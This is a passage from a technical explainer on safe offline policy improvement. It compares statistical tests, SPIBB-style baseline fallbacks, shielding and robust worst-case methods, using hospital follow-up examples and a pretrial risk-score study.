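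Thomas and colleagues recommend Daedalus2 anyway, because they expect the bias to be small and outweighed by the benefit of additional test records. With the strict bound, the guarantee still holds until the first change of policy. Their experiments partly support the recommendation. With 200 attempts at Mountain Car, a single search using an approximate bound scored about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Daedalus2 scored between 0.7 and 0.86 because it collected later records under better policies. The low error rates were also measured on Daedalus2, so they are evidence about the version that lacks a full proof. But they cover only three test problems, and a hospital shouldn't rely on them for a decision that affects patients.

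Some methods allow a developer to reuse test records and still keep a guarantee. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) considers a developer who repeatedly modifies an algorithm and tests each version on the same data. An earlier approach gives the developer only coarse results and corrects for every modification the developer might have tried.

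If the developer learns only whether each version passed, 12 tests in a row can lead to at most 4,095 different versions. Dividing δ by 4,095 raises the multiplier in a bell-curve bound from 1.645 to about 4.2 and requires roughly four times as many records. Feng and colleagues loosened this correction by accounting for the tendency of successive versions to perform similarly. In their experiments, their procedures approved many more beneficial modifications than the earlier approach while still controlling the rate of bad approvals.

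*Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) tests several candidates on the same records but controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of bad policies among those approved. This guarantee is weaker than the requirement, which limits the chance of approving even one bad policy. If the method approves 20 policies at a rate of 5 percent, one of them may be bad on average.

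### Testing several cutoffs at once

A policy chosen using a small search set may be a poor choice, and if the organisation tests only that policy, it has no other to try if the test fails. CSPI-MT (calibrated safe policy improvement with multiple testing) therefore tests a shortlist. Cho and colleagues designed it for threshold policies, which treat everyone whose score is at or above a cutoff. For example, a threshold policy might refer patients to a specialist when their risk score is at least 7. Lowering the cutoff to 6 would change the decision only for patients who score at least 6 but below 7.

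Like High Confidence Policy Improvement, the method uses a fifth of the records for the search, but it directly estimates each cutoff's gain over the baseline, using a doubly robust estimator. The simpler version, CSPI, tests only the cutoff with the highest product of estimated gain and estimated chance of passing.

CSPI's criterion can lead to a different choice from the rule of Thomas and colleagues. In the version B example, the full change has about an 18 percent chance of passing and would prevent 39 readmissions per 1,000 patients, which averages to about 7 when failed tests count as zero. The 10 percent mixture has a 64 percent chance of passing but would prevent only 4, which averages to 2.5. By CSPI's criterion, the hospital should therefore test the full change. The choice affects the hospital's expected gain, but the test limits the risk in the same way for both options.

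CSPI-MT starts its shortlist with the cutoff most likely to pass. It then tries cutoffs with higher estimated gains, beginning with those whose estimates are most closely correlated with the first cutoff's. It adds a cutoff only if it predicts that every cutoff on the list will still pass after the correction for multiple tests.

The correction depends on how the estimates vary together, so the analyst calculates their covariances and simulates thousands of sets of errors with the same covariances. The multiplier for the bounds is the number of standard errors that the largest error in a set exceeds only 5 percent of the time. For two cutoffs whose estimates have a correlation of 0.9, the multiplier is about 1.80, compared with 1.645 for one cutoff and 1.96 if the analyst halves δ. The bounds then all hold at once with 95 percent confidence, at least for large samples. The analyst can therefore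 choose any cutoff that passes, and Cho and colleagues choose the one with the highest estimated gain on all the records.

They compared their methods, CSPI and CSPI-MT, with High Confidence Policy Improvement on synthetic data and on a randomised experiment comparing public and private job counselling for 33,797 unemployed people in France. The policies used age as the score. At δ = 0.05, both new methods found an improvement more than twice as often on two synthetic problems as the older method with Student's t, and about 50 percent more often on the French data. When treating nobody was best, all the methods kept their error rates below δ.

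Much of this advantage comes from the doubly robust estimate, since CSPI shares the advantage but tests only one cutoff. On the synthetic data, the outcome model also had the correct form, which an analyst can't count on in practice. CSPI-MT's shortlist helped most when the score was only weakly related to who benefited and many people did not respond to treatment. The older method's strict version never found an improvement, but Cho and colleagues had replaced its truncated bound with Hoeffding's inequality, which is usually much looser, so this result is little evidence of how the original algorithm would perform. Sawarni and colleagues also test several candidates on separate records in their method for policies that can abstain.

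### What each method costs

If an organisation has a fixed list of K candidates, it can skip the search and use all its records for testing. With the Bonferroni correction, it tests each candidate at δ/K, so by the union bound the total failure probability is at most δ. It can then adopt any candidate that passes.

Testing in a fixed order avoids dividing δ among the candidates. The organisation ranks the candidates before seeing the records, tests each one at the full δ and stops at the first failure. It can approve a bad candidate only if it approves the first bad one on the list, which has a probability of at most δ. But after an early failure, it never tests the candidates further down.

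Suppose the hospital in version A has 20 proposed rules. One would raise the success rate by 0.02, and the other 19 are exactly as good as the baseline. The estimates have the same standard error as in the earlier calculations for version A, their errors are independent, and the tolerance is 0.01.

| Method | Chance that the better rule passes, with 4,000 records | Records needed for an 80 percent chance |
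|---|---|---|
| Single test, a fifth of the records for the search | 15% | 43,000 |
| Single test, half of the records for the search | 21% | 17,000 |
| Bonferroni correction for 20 rules | 52% | 6,600 |
| Fixed order, better rule ranked first | 89% | 3,100 |
| Fixed order, better rule ranked second | 22% | 27,000 |

A single test does badly here because the search, with only 800 records, finds the better rule just 19 percent of the time. If the hospital already knew which rule to test, setting aside a fifth of its records would raise the total it needs by only a quarter.

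A fixed order works well when the hospital has a good reason for its ranking. Mixtures are an ideal case. The hospital might test a 10 percent mixture of its new policy, then 20 percent, and so on. Each bound is proportional to α, so a larger mixture can pass only if all the smaller ones do. Stopping at the first failure therefore never makes the hospital miss a mixture that would have passed.

The Bonferroni correction needs more records than necessary when the candidates are similar, because their tests tend to err together. CSPI-MT's correction is better in that case. Neither correction can be used alone when a learning algorithm can produce an unlimited number of policies. The hospital then needs a separate set of records for the search, at least to draw up a shortlist.

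*SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) compares single tests and the Bonferroni correction with a new method that uses the same records to select policies and test them. The method adds random noise to the lower bounds when it selects a shortlist, so that no single record has much influence on which policies are included. This limits how much the selection favours policies that look good by chance, and a stricter δ in the final test accounts for the remaining effect.

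They tried all three approaches on 2,949 policies for sending text messages to a technology company's customers. A policy had to improve customer retention without raising the cost of messages by more than 50 percent. With strict bounds and 12,000 records, SNPL found an acceptable policy in 99 percent of simulations, while no other method did so in more than 34 percent.

The results were different on synthetic data with larger effects. With 2,500 candidates, the Bonferroni correction found an improvement in 54 percent of simulations, a single test that used a quarter of the records for the search did so in 51 percent, and SNPL in only 20 percent. But the single test's average gain was higher, at 0.051 compared with 0.036 for the Bonferroni correction. When Cho and colleagues reduced the number of candidates to 500, the Bonferroni correction did better on both measures, with improvements in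 63 percent of simulations and an average gain of 0.050.

The test set must not be too small either. On the text-message data, one version of the single test used three-quarters of the records for the search. When it used approximate bounds and had 500 records or fewer in total, up to 44 percent of the policies it approved broke one of the limits.

Even SNPL needed separate records to create the candidates. The company had used most of its roughly 1.2 million records to learn the 2,949 policies, leaving only about 13,000 for selecting and testing one.

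## Keeping the existing policy where records are thin

A safety test passes or fails a policy as a whole. If the candidate fails, the hospital keeps its baseline for every patient, even if it has thousands of records about some decisions and only a handful about others. The hospital can instead change the policy only where it has enough records and keep the baseline everywhere else. The best-known method is safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), by Laroche and colleagues. "Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the baseline and is unrelated to the bootstrap used to compute lower bounds.

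### Copying the baseline's probabilities

SPIBB is for problems with a limited number of states and actions. The analyst needs the records, the baseline's probabilities and a threshold N, and then takes these steps:

1. Count how many records there are of each action in each state.
2. Use the records to estimate each action's average reward and the probability of each next state.
3. Mark every pair of a state and an action with fewer than N records as thin.
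4. Starting from the baseline, calculate the value of every action in this estimated environment, assuming that the current policy makes all later decisions.
5. In each state, give every thin action exactly the probability it has under the baseline. Give all the remaining probability to the well-recorded action with the highest value.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the policy stops changing.

Laroche and colleagues prove that these steps lead to the best policy in the estimated environment among all policies that copy the baseline for state-action pairs with few records.

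Suppose the hospital offers its high-risk patients four kinds of follow-up, has 200 records of such patients and sets N at 20. The last three columns show the probability of each kind of follow-up under three possible new policies.

| Follow-up | Baseline | Records | Successes | Free optimisation | SPIBB | Looser SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.45 | 90 | 63 (70%) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
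| Intensive | 0.50 | 100 | 78 (78%) | 0 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Home monitoring | 0.03 | 6 | 6 (100%) | 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Telephone calls | 0.02 | 4 | 1 (25%) | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |

SPIBB moves the 45 percent of patients on standard follow-up to intensive follow-up, for an estimated gain of 0.45 × 0.08, or 0.036. The thin records for home monitoring and telephone calls don't affect this estimate, because SPIBB's policy uses each as often as the existing policy does, so any error in their success rates cancels out of the comparison. Without that constraint, an analyst would give everyone home monitoring because it worked for six patients.

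Copying the baseline where records are thin also makes the new policy easier to test. The two policies match there, so each of those records has an importance weight of exactly 1. The 200 records have an effective sample size of about 108, compared with 6 for the policy that gives everyone home monitoring.

The looser version of SPIBB may give an action with few records less probability than the baseline does, but never more. In the example, it drops telephone calls on the evidence of four patients. Laroche and colleagues have no safety proof for this version, since it can drop an action on so little evidence. The hospital would also stop collecting records about telephone calls, so it could never find out whether those four patients were typical.

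A policy that copies only the probability of each action can still depart from the old practice. Doctors might have reserved telephone calls for patients with a supportive family, without noting this in the records. A policy that calls the same share of patients, 2 percent, but picks them at random would then do worse than the doctors did.

### The theorem

Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions and V_max the largest total reward that a policy can earn. Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the value of the SPIBB policy is at most ζ below the baseline's, where

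ζ = [ 4 V_max / (1 − γ) ] √( (2/N) ln(2 S A 2^S / δ) ) − [ V̂(new) − V̂(baseline) ].

Here ζ is calculated rather than set in advance by the hospital as a tolerance. The first part allows for errors in the estimated environment and shrinks as N grows. The second part subtracts the improvement the analyst sees there.

The proof first shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the total error in the next-state probabilities of each well-recorded pair is at most the square root in the formula. An error of this size at every step can change a policy's estimated value by at most 2 V_max / (1 − γ) times that square root. Comparing two policies doubles this bound, which gives the factor of 4.

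The proof does not require an accurate estimate for each pair with few records. It joins each run of thinly recorded choices to the well-recorded choice before it and treats them as one longer action. The records are evidence of where these longer actions lead only if the baseline made the thinly recorded choices, so the theorem assumes that the baseline produced the records.

For a fixed V_max, the first part of ζ is proportional to 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the horizon, or the number of steps that matter. The number of records needed therefore grows with the square of the horizon. This is the method's main theoretical advantage over importance weighting, which can need exponentially more records as sequences get longer.

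### Millions of records in theory, five in practice

Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a five-by-five gridworld with 25 states and 4 actions, where the start and the goal are in opposite corners. The only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. The baseline policy is worth 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6, which correspond to reaching the goal in roughly 18 and 10 moves.

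Suppose an analyst wants 95 percent confidence that a new policy will lose no more than 0.1. If every pair had at least

N = [ 8 V_max² / (ζ² (1 − γ)²) ] ln(2 S A 2^S / δ)

records, the analyst could optimise freely without a fallback. In the gridworld, this is 8 × 100 × 400 × 25.6, or about 8.2 million records for each of the 100 pairs. SPIBB lets the analyst leave some pairs below the threshold, but its own theorem is less favourable. As *More for Less* sets out, the 8 becomes 32 if the analyst doesn't count on any estimated improvement in advance. The threshold is then about 32.8 million.

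Laroche and colleagues set N between 5 and 20 in their main experiments. The next table gives the first part of ζ for several thresholds in the gridworld.

| Records required per pair (N) | Loss that the theorem allows, before subtracting the estimated improvement |
|---|---|
| 5 | 256 |
| 20 | 128 |
| 200 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 18 |
| 2 million | 0.4 |
| 32.8 million | 0.1 |

The baseline is worth 0.4 in the gridworld and no policy can be worth less than 0, so a new policy can do at most 0.4 worse than the baseline. When N is 5 or 20, the theorem's bound on the loss is no smaller than 0.4, so it guarantees nothing.

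Much of the gap between theory and practice arises because the theorem allows for the worst possible error in every transition at once. For the hospital's original one-step problem, with two risk groups, two kinds of follow-up and a tolerance of 0.01, the theorem requires about 2.1 million records for each combination of group and follow-up. A bell-curve test in version A needed about 3,100 records in total.

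*More for Less* reduces the requirement without changing the algorithm. Its proof breaks each transition with many possible next states into a chain of two-way choices. This removes the term 2^S, so the threshold grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of in proportion to it. For the gridworld, the threshold falls only from 32.8 million to about 18 million. For an environment with 1,000 states and otherwise identical settings, it falls from about 900 million to 28 million, which is still far more than a hospital could collect.

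At small thresholds, SPIBB only prevents changes to how often the policy uses actions with very few records, and a threshold of 5 makes this protection weak. In version B, 1,000 records contain about 10 high-risk patients on intensive follow-up. Suppose intensive follow-up succeeds for only 60 percent of high-risk patients, compared with 70 percent for standard follow-up. There is still about a 17 percent chance that at least eight of the ten will succeed, and SPIBB will then move every high-risk patient to the worse treatment. The overall success rate would fall by almost five percentage points, or five times the tolerance. With a threshold of 20, SPIBB would leave these patients' care unchanged.

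An organisation that uses a small threshold should therefore treat the SPIBB policy as a candidate and test it on separate records.

### What happened in the worst runs

The evidence for small thresholds is experimental. In the gridworld, a move goes in the chosen direction 75 percent of the time, in the opposite direction 5 percent, and to each side 10 percent. Laroche and colleagues generated a set of records with the baseline, trained a policy with each method, and calculated each policy's true value. They repeated this 100,000 times and reported the average over all runs and over the worst 1 percent.

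Unconstrained optimisation beat the baseline on average, but its worst runs were poor even with many records. The baseline took some actions so rarely that even a large set contained only one or two examples of each. If those examples happened to end well, the new policy could rely on those actions.

With N at 5, the looser version of SPIBB stayed above the baseline even in the worst 1 percent of runs, so fewer than 1 percent of its policies were worse than the baseline. The strict version did slightly less well, falling below the baseline only when the threshold was low and the records covered just 10 attempts. With N at 20, both versions were more cautious but still came close to the best policy when records were plentiful.

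A rival method that penalises rarely recorded actions performed equally well on average, but only with its penalty set at 0.003. At 0.002 or less it behaved like unconstrained optimisation, and at 0.004 or more it produced policies that ignored the goal. Even at 0.003, some runs with few records were disastrous. High Confidence Policy Improvement was nearly safe, but Laroche and colleagues reported it at δ = 0.9, the setting that performed best, where the guarantee permits a failure rate of up to 90%. The researchers could choose such settings because they knew the true value of every policy, which a hospital would not know.

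The looser version did well partly because the baseline was sensible. An action that a sensible policy rarely takes is often a bad one, so dropping it usually helps. When Laroche and colleagues collected the records with random moves, the strict version did slightly better than the looser one. With those records, both versions sometimes fell below the baseline when N was 10 or less and there were no more than 20 attempts.

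They also generated random environments with 50 states and 4 actions, and tested baselines of varying quality. When the baseline was only a tenth of the way from random choice to the best policy, free optimisation did very well, even in the worst runs, and SPIBB was too cautious when there were few records. When the baseline was nine-tenths of the way there, only the two SPIBB versions counted as safe in the worst 1 percent of runs. SPIBB is therefore most useful to an organisation whose baseline is already good.

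"Safe" allowed for some loss here, and Laroche and colleagues still consider a loss of half the remaining distance to the best policy a good result. This is reasonable, since that loss is only 5 percent of the difference between random choice and the best policy. But they also say that their theorem predicts such a loss. With N at 10, the theorem allows a loss of about 236 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too loose to predict any particular loss.

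In larger problems, counting stops working because no two records share the same state. Laroche and colleagues studied a simulated helicopter whose position and speed vary continuously. The policy chooses among nine combinations of thrust. A flight ends when the helicopter leaves the area or goes too fast. Leaving the area gives a reward that depends on where it leaves, and going too fast gives a reward of −1. Instead of counting records, they scored each record with the same action from 0 to 1 by how close its state was to the state in question, then added up the scores. A neural network estimated the value of each action.

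The ordinary neural-network method, which has no fallback, did very badly. With 10,000 recorded steps it averaged 0.22, and in the worst 10 percent of 300 runs it averaged −1, the lowest possible score. SPIBB improved on the baseline's average when N was at least 1, and on the baseline's worst 10 percent when N was at least 8. The theorem does not cover the neural-network version of SPIBB, so only these experiments support it. Distance was also a natural measure of similarity for a helicopter, but a hospital would have to decide what makes two patients similar.

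### A budget instead of a threshold

With N at 20, SPIBB treats 19 records as too few and 20 as enough. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced this threshold with a budget for each state. The new policy must satisfy

Σₐ e(x, a) × |P_new(a | x) − P_old(a | x)| ≤ ε,

where e(x, a) limits the estimation error for action a in state x, and ε is the budget. The error limit shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so a large change to a well-recorded action can cost as much as a small change to a thin one.

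In the example with four kinds of follow-up, moving 45 percent of patients from standard to intensive follow-up would cost as much as moving 18 percent from standard follow-up to home monitoring. Home monitoring has the higher estimated gain, 0.054 compared with 0.036, so the analyst could expand it because it worked for six patients. The budget limits how many patients this would affect but doesn't make the evidence stronger.

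In random environments with a strong baseline, the soft version beat SPIBB both on average and in the worst 1 percent of runs. It also beat SPIBB on the helicopter task.

The proof of its safety has held up less well. Nadjahi and colleagues proved a limit on the loss for an algorithm that stops after one round of improvement. For the full algorithm, they had to assume that the error limit for the next decision is, on average, only slightly larger than for the current one (at most about 5 percent larger when γ is 0.95).

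This is a demanding assumption. If an action has 100 records and leads equally often to two states that the policy reaches no other way, each state has about 50 records. If the baseline then chooses equally often between two actions in each state, each of those actions has about 25 records, and the error limit has doubled.

In 2022, other researchers showed that the full algorithm is not provably safe. They proposed a corrected version with a valid proof and only slightly lower average performance. They also found that penalising uncertain actions tends to give better results on average, while restricting changes to the policy gives better results in the worst 1 percent of runs, especially when records are scarce.

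All these methods need the probability that the baseline policy chooses each treatment. Estimating these probabilities from doctors' past choices works well in a state with 200 records. But the fallback matters most in states with three or four records, where the estimate only reflects the treatments doctors chose for those few patients. A hospital would do better to send such cases to its doctors, since their decisions are the actual baseline policy.

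### Using knowledge from outside the records

An analyst may know that two probabilities are equal without knowing their values. On a slippery grid, for example, the chance of slipping may be the same on every square. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* pools the records of all state-action pairs that share the same probabilities. A pair with three records of its own might then count as having 300. The paper also removes an action in advance if its best possible outcome is worse than what the policy is guaranteed to achieve without it.

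These techniques reduced the records needed by a factor of about 100 in several test problems. But in three of the problems, the worst runs were worse than those of ordinary SPIBB, because one wrong estimate now affected many pairs. Raising N from 200 to 1,000 reduced this effect in rock-paper-scissors.

Every loss reported in the paper stayed within the theoretical limit, but with N at 200 that limit was about 41 for rock-paper-scissors and about 2,895 for a taxi-driving problem. In the gridworld table, the same threshold allows a loss 100 times larger than any that could occur, so staying within such limits can mean little.

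SPIBB also copies the baseline's mistakes where records are thin. If the baseline occasionally makes a dangerous choice there, the new policy will make it just as often. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* addresses this with a shield, which is a list of allowed actions for each state. The analyst must know which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. The analyst uses the records to calculate a range for each transition probability, then calculates the highest probability of ending in an unsafe state that those ranges allow. The shield removes any action for which this probability is too high. It also removes these actions from the baseline and divides their probability equally among the remaining actions.

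The new policy's guarantee is then relative to the shielded baseline, not the policy in use. Suppose the hospital's baseline has a success rate of 80%, but the shield removes a treatment that usually works and the rate falls to 76%. A new policy that is no worse than the shielded baseline could still be four percentage points worse than current practice.

Few records also make the shield unreliable. In the paper's random environments, the range for an action with three records covers every probability from 0 to 1, and narrowing it to within 0.1 either way takes about 480 records. When no action in a state passes, the shield allows the one that comes closest to passing and others with similar risk. This is practical, but the safety guarantee no longer applies in that state.

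The shield still worked well in experiments of 1,000 runs each, with N between 3 and 7. In a version of Pac-Man with about 118,000 states, the worst 1 percent of shielded runs did better than the average run without a shield, regardless of the number of records. On Frozen Lake, where a policy must cross a grid without falling into holes, shielded policies built from few records avoided the holes but did not reach the goal.

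### Letting the baseline decide where good policies disagree

If the hospital describes each patient by age, blood pressure and 20 other measurements, it can't count records for each state. Sawarni and colleagues instead identify doubtful cases by checking where policies that seem about equally good make different choices. Their method applies to single decisions between two treatments. The analyst first chooses a class of simple policies, such as decision trees with three levels.

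Suppose the class contains rules that give intensive follow-up to everyone whose risk score is at or above some cutoff. The method then works as follows:

1. Using half of the training records, find the policy with the highest estimated value. Say this is a cutoff of 6.
2. List the policies whose estimated value is so close that chance could explain the difference. Say these are cutoffs of 5 and 8.
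3. For each policy on the list, create a version that abstains wherever that policy disagrees with the best one. The version for a cutoff of 5 abstains for patients who score 5, and the version for a cutoff of 8 abstains for those who score 6 or 7.
4. Using the other half of the training records, choose the version with the highest estimated value, counting each abstention as a coin toss between the treatments plus a small bonus p.

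A larger bonus makes the policy abstain more readily. Choosing the better treatment beats a coin toss by half the difference between the two success rates, so a bonus p of 0.05 makes abstaining worthwhile when the rates differ by less than 0.10.

Sawarni and colleagues also connect the bonus to outdated records. If outcomes may have shifted by up to α since the hospital collected its records, and abstaining means actually tossing a coin, the policy that maximises the score with p = α/2 has the best worst-case value. A hospital that allows for a shift of up to 0.04 would set p at 0.02.

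With the bonus, the policy's shortfall compared with the best policy in the class shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of records. Ten times as many records reduce it to about a tenth, compared with about a third at the usual rate of 1/√n. But this result gives the policy credit for abstaining, and without that credit the guaranteed rate is 1/√n again.

A hospital must give every patient some follow-up, so it lets the baseline decide whenever the policy abstains. Since the baseline might be worse than a coin toss in those cases, Sawarni and colleagues test the combined policy on separate records. They train policies with bonuses for abstaining of 0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, then test them in that order and approve the first one whose lower bound shows an improvement over the baseline. A larger bonus usually makes the policy abstain more often, which brings the combined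 policy closer to the baseline. This leaves less room for improvement but makes the comparison less noisy.

Continuing to test after a failure requires dividing δ by five, which raises the multiplier in the bell-curve bound from 1.645 to 2.33. But the guarantee comes from testing the actual policy, which makes it far more useful than SPIBB's theorem at practical thresholds.

In simulations, the abstention method was compared with High Confidence Policy Improvement and with a simpler method that tests only the policy with the highest estimated value. With 500 records or fewer, the simpler method did best, probably because a policy needs about 60 percent more test records to pass at δ/5 than at δ with the same probability, and because the abstention method also splits its training records in two. With 1,000 records or more, the abstention method found improvements most often, and the policies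 it approved had the largest average gain.

The rate of wrong approvals stayed within the limit, but each setting had only 100 repetitions, so a true rate of 8 percent in one of them could have gone unnoticed. The simulations also used known logging probabilities. Sawarni and colleagues say running the method efficiently on decision trees is still an open problem.

Neither SPIBB nor abstention can help the hospital in version C, where no high-risk patient has ever received intensive follow-up. SPIBB would copy the baseline's probability of zero, and the abstention method assumes that both treatments had a positive probability for every kind of patient, which is not true here. The hospital would keep all its high-risk patients on standard follow-up, even if intensive follow-up were much better.

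## When the records cannot settle the question

A million more records collected under the same rule would not help the hospital in version C. Its baseline is deterministic, meaning patients with the same recorded characteristics always receive the same care, so none of the new records would be for a high-risk patient on intensive follow-up.

More records don't help either when people acted on something nobody recorded. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) gives the example of hormone replacement therapy in the Women's Health Initiative, which ran an observational study and a randomised trial in parallel. In the observational study, women who took hormones had 40 to 50 percent less coronary heart disease. In the trial, the hormone group had so much more of it that the researchers stopped treatment early. A likely explanation is that women who chose hormones also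 tended to exercise more and eat better, in which case a larger observational study would have produced the same wrong result with a narrower confidence interval.

The third difficulty arises when the new policy includes an action that has never been tried. If the hospital is considering home visits by a nurse but has never offered them, its records don't show how patients would respond to them.

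In each of these situations, the records can narrow a policy's value only to a range. Researchers call this partial identification. An organisation can make a guaranteed choice only by adding assumptions from outside the records.

### The best worst-case gain

A model, in this section, is a complete account of how each kind of patient would fare under each kind of care. The analyst considers every model that fits both the records and the stated assumptions. Call this set M. For each policy π, the analyst finds the model in M under which π compares worst with the baseline, then chooses the policy whose worst comparison is best:

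choose π to maximise min over m in M of [ V(π, m) − V(baseline, m) ].

If the true model m* is in M and the baseline is one of the policies the analyst may choose, the chosen policy cannot be worse than the baseline. The proof takes two lines:

V(new, m*) − V(baseline, m*) ≥ min over M of [ V(new, m) − V(baseline, m) ], because m* is in M,

≥ min over M of [ V(baseline, m) − V(baseline, m) ] = 0, because the analyst could have chosen the baseline.

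In version C, suppose the records establish that 90 percent of low-risk patients and 70 percent of high-risk patients succeed with standard follow-up, so the baseline's value is 0.80. The new policy's value could be anywhere from 0.45, if intensive follow-up works for no high-risk patients, to 0.95, if it works for all of them. The gain is therefore between −0.35 and +0.15.

Suppose the hospital assumes that intensive follow-up lowers a high-risk patient's chance of success by at most 0.01. High-risk patients are half of the population, so the lower end of the range rises to −0.005. This is within the tolerance of 0.01, so the new policy passes.

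The hospital could have reached this result without the records, because the assumption limits the loss directly. The rule above wouldn't select the new policy, because its worst-case gain is −0.005 and the baseline's is 0. To switch, the hospital would need a different rule, such as choosing the policy it expects to do best among those with a worst-case gain of at least −ζ.

### Comparing both policies in the same model

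*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) applies the same rule to sequences of decisions. Here a model consists of the probabilities of moving from each state to the next under each action. The records give an estimate of these probabilities and a limit on its error, and M contains every model within that limit of the estimate.

Their rule evaluates the new policy and the baseline in the same model. A more common test compares the new policy's worst result with the baseline's best, even if no single model could produce both. Petrik and colleagues give an example in which the baseline makes a poor choice in a well-understood state and the best choice in a poorly understood one. Depending on how the poorly understood state behaves, the baseline earns −10 or +10, and a better policy earns −9 or +11. The common test compares −9 with +10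 and rejects the better policy. It would also reject the baseline as a replacement for itself, since −10 is less than +10. But in either model the better policy earns 1 more than the baseline, so a comparison within each model approves it.

This comparison is harder to compute. An analyst can find the worst model for a single policy by working backwards through the states, choosing in each one the probabilities that lead to the worst continuation. With two policies, a bad transition may hurt both. Whether it hurts the new policy more depends on how often each policy reaches that state, which depends on the probabilities chosen elsewhere, so the analyst can't choose them one state at a time. Petrik and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, even when the new policy is fixed and the analyst only has to find the worst model for the comparison.

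The problem becomes manageable if the analyst knows exactly what happens under the baseline's actions. The baseline's value is then a constant, so the analyst only has to find the new policy's worst case. Petrik and colleagues use this as an approximation, setting the error limits for the baseline's actions to zero. This is reasonable when the baseline produced plenty of records. But if those limits are not really zero, the true model may lie outside M, and the two-line proof no longer applies.

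In a simulation of customers using a website, the approximation improved on the baseline even with few records. Optimising for the estimated model alone sometimes gave policies much worse than the baseline.

The best policy may also have to choose actions at random. Suppose one action gains 1 over the baseline in one model and nothing in another, while a second action does the reverse. Neither action alone guarantees any gain, but choosing between them with a fair coin guarantees an average gain of 0.5 in both models.

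### Extending a fixed rule to similar cases

An assumption is more useful when it lets the analyst use results from patients who received a treatment to estimate results for similar patients who did not. Suppose the hospital now gives patients a risk score from 0 to 10 and always provides intensive follow-up at 8 or above. It assumes the success rate under either kind of follow-up changes by at most two percentage points for each point on the score. Ben-Michael and colleagues call this a Lipschitz assumption. If 75 percent of patients who score 8 succeed with intensive follow-up, the assumption gives a range for the success rate that patients with lower scores would have with the same follow-up.

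| Risk score | Success with standard follow-up (recorded) | Success with intensive follow-up (possible range) | Worst-case gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 70% | 73% to 77% | +3 points |
| 6 | 72% | 71% to 79% | −1 point |
| 5 | 74% | 69% to 81% | −5 points |

The hospital would lower its cutoff from 8 to 7 and no further. The range widens with distance from the old cutoff, so the method mostly changes decisions near that cutoff. Ben-Michael and colleagues constructed an example in which a treatment helped everyone, but the baseline policy gave it only to people above a cutoff. Treating everyone would have raised the policy's value by 4.2 percent. The safe policy lowered the cutoff part of the way and raised the value by 2.5 percent.

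The hospital could also assume that the effects of different characteristics add up. Suppose it gives intensive follow-up only to patients who are over 75 and live alone. With standard follow-up, 90 percent of patients with neither characteristic succeed, compared with 84 percent of patients over 75 who live with others and 86 percent of younger patients who live alone. If these reductions of 6 and 4 percentage points add up, 80 percent of patients with both characteristics would succeed with standard follow-up. If only 78 percent of them succeed with intensive follow-up, the hospital can safely withdraw it. But it can't safely extend intensive follow-up to anyone else, because its records show how well intensive follow-up works only for patients with both characteristics.

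These examples treat the recorded success rates as exact. With a limited number of records, Ben-Michael and colleagues replace each rate with a confidence interval and include every model that fits the intervals. They prove that the resulting policy's loss relative to the baseline is, with high probability, at most a term for the complexity of the policies considered plus

14 C √( ln(1/δ) / n ),

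where C is the largest possible utility of an outcome. For success rates, C is 1. With δ at 0.05, bringing this term down to the hospital's tolerance of 0.01 would take about 5.9 million records. As with SPIBB, the theorem shows that the method works with enough data, but it does not certify a policy learned from a few thousand cases.

### The Dane County risk score

Dane County's risk score, the Public Safety Assessment, uses nine facts about an arrestee's age, charges and criminal history. One of its results is a flag to warn the judge of a raised risk of new violent crime. A current violent offence counts for two points, or three if the person is 20 or younger. A pending charge and an earlier conviction each add one point, and earlier violent convictions add one or two. The flag always appears at four points or more and never appears below that.

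Chance decided whether the judge saw the assessment in each of the 1,891 cases, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could compare cases with and without it at each number of points. This gave them the effect of an assessment without a flag for people with up to three points, and of an assessment with a flag for people with four or more. To evaluate a higher cutoff, they also needed the effect of an assessment without a flag on people with four or five points, but none of the cases included such an assessment.

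They assumed that each effect changes by at most a fixed amount per point. This is weaker than assuming that crime rates change smoothly with points, because people with many points may reoffend far more often than people with few, even if the assessment affects both groups similarly. They set the limit at three times the largest change between neighbouring estimates. This gave a limit of 0.047 for assessments without a flag and 1.3 for those with one.

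An effect on the chance of a crime can only lie between −1 and 1, so a limit of 1.3 per point rules out almost nothing. The data therefore gave no support for flagging more people, but flagging fewer remained an option. The limit was so large because the estimated effect jumped between five and six points. By rough arithmetic, only about 15 people in the study had six points, so the jump may be mostly due to chance.

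The researchers also had to decide how bad a flag is compared with a violent crime. A flag may lead to detention, which is expensive for the county and harms the person detained. They gave each flag a penalty of 1 and tried different penalties for a new violent crime. They set the confidence level at 80 percent, which allows a 20 percent chance of failure, four times the chance allowed for the hospital.

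When a violent crime counted as 1 to 11 times as bad as a flag, the safe rule raised the cutoff from four points to six, which would remove 95 percent of flags. At 11 times or more, it kept the existing cutoff. This break-even point means that in the worst model, removing 11 flags leads to about one additional violent crime. This worst case is very cautious, since only 5.8 percent of all the people in the study were involved in a new violent crime.

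The higher cutoff is safe only in the sense that its total cost is no higher than the existing cutoff's. The experiment did not show that violent crime would stay the same with fewer flags. Violent crime could rise under the new rule and the guarantee would still hold, because the savings from fewer flags would make up for the increase.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for improvements in other parts of the system, using the assumption that effects add up.

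| What they allowed to change | Where the safe rule changed | Where it kept the status quo |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff for the flag | From four points to six, if a violent crime costs less than 11 flags | At higher costs |
| Points for each risk factor | Fewer points for earlier violent convictions, if a violent crime costs less than about 5 flags | At higher costs |
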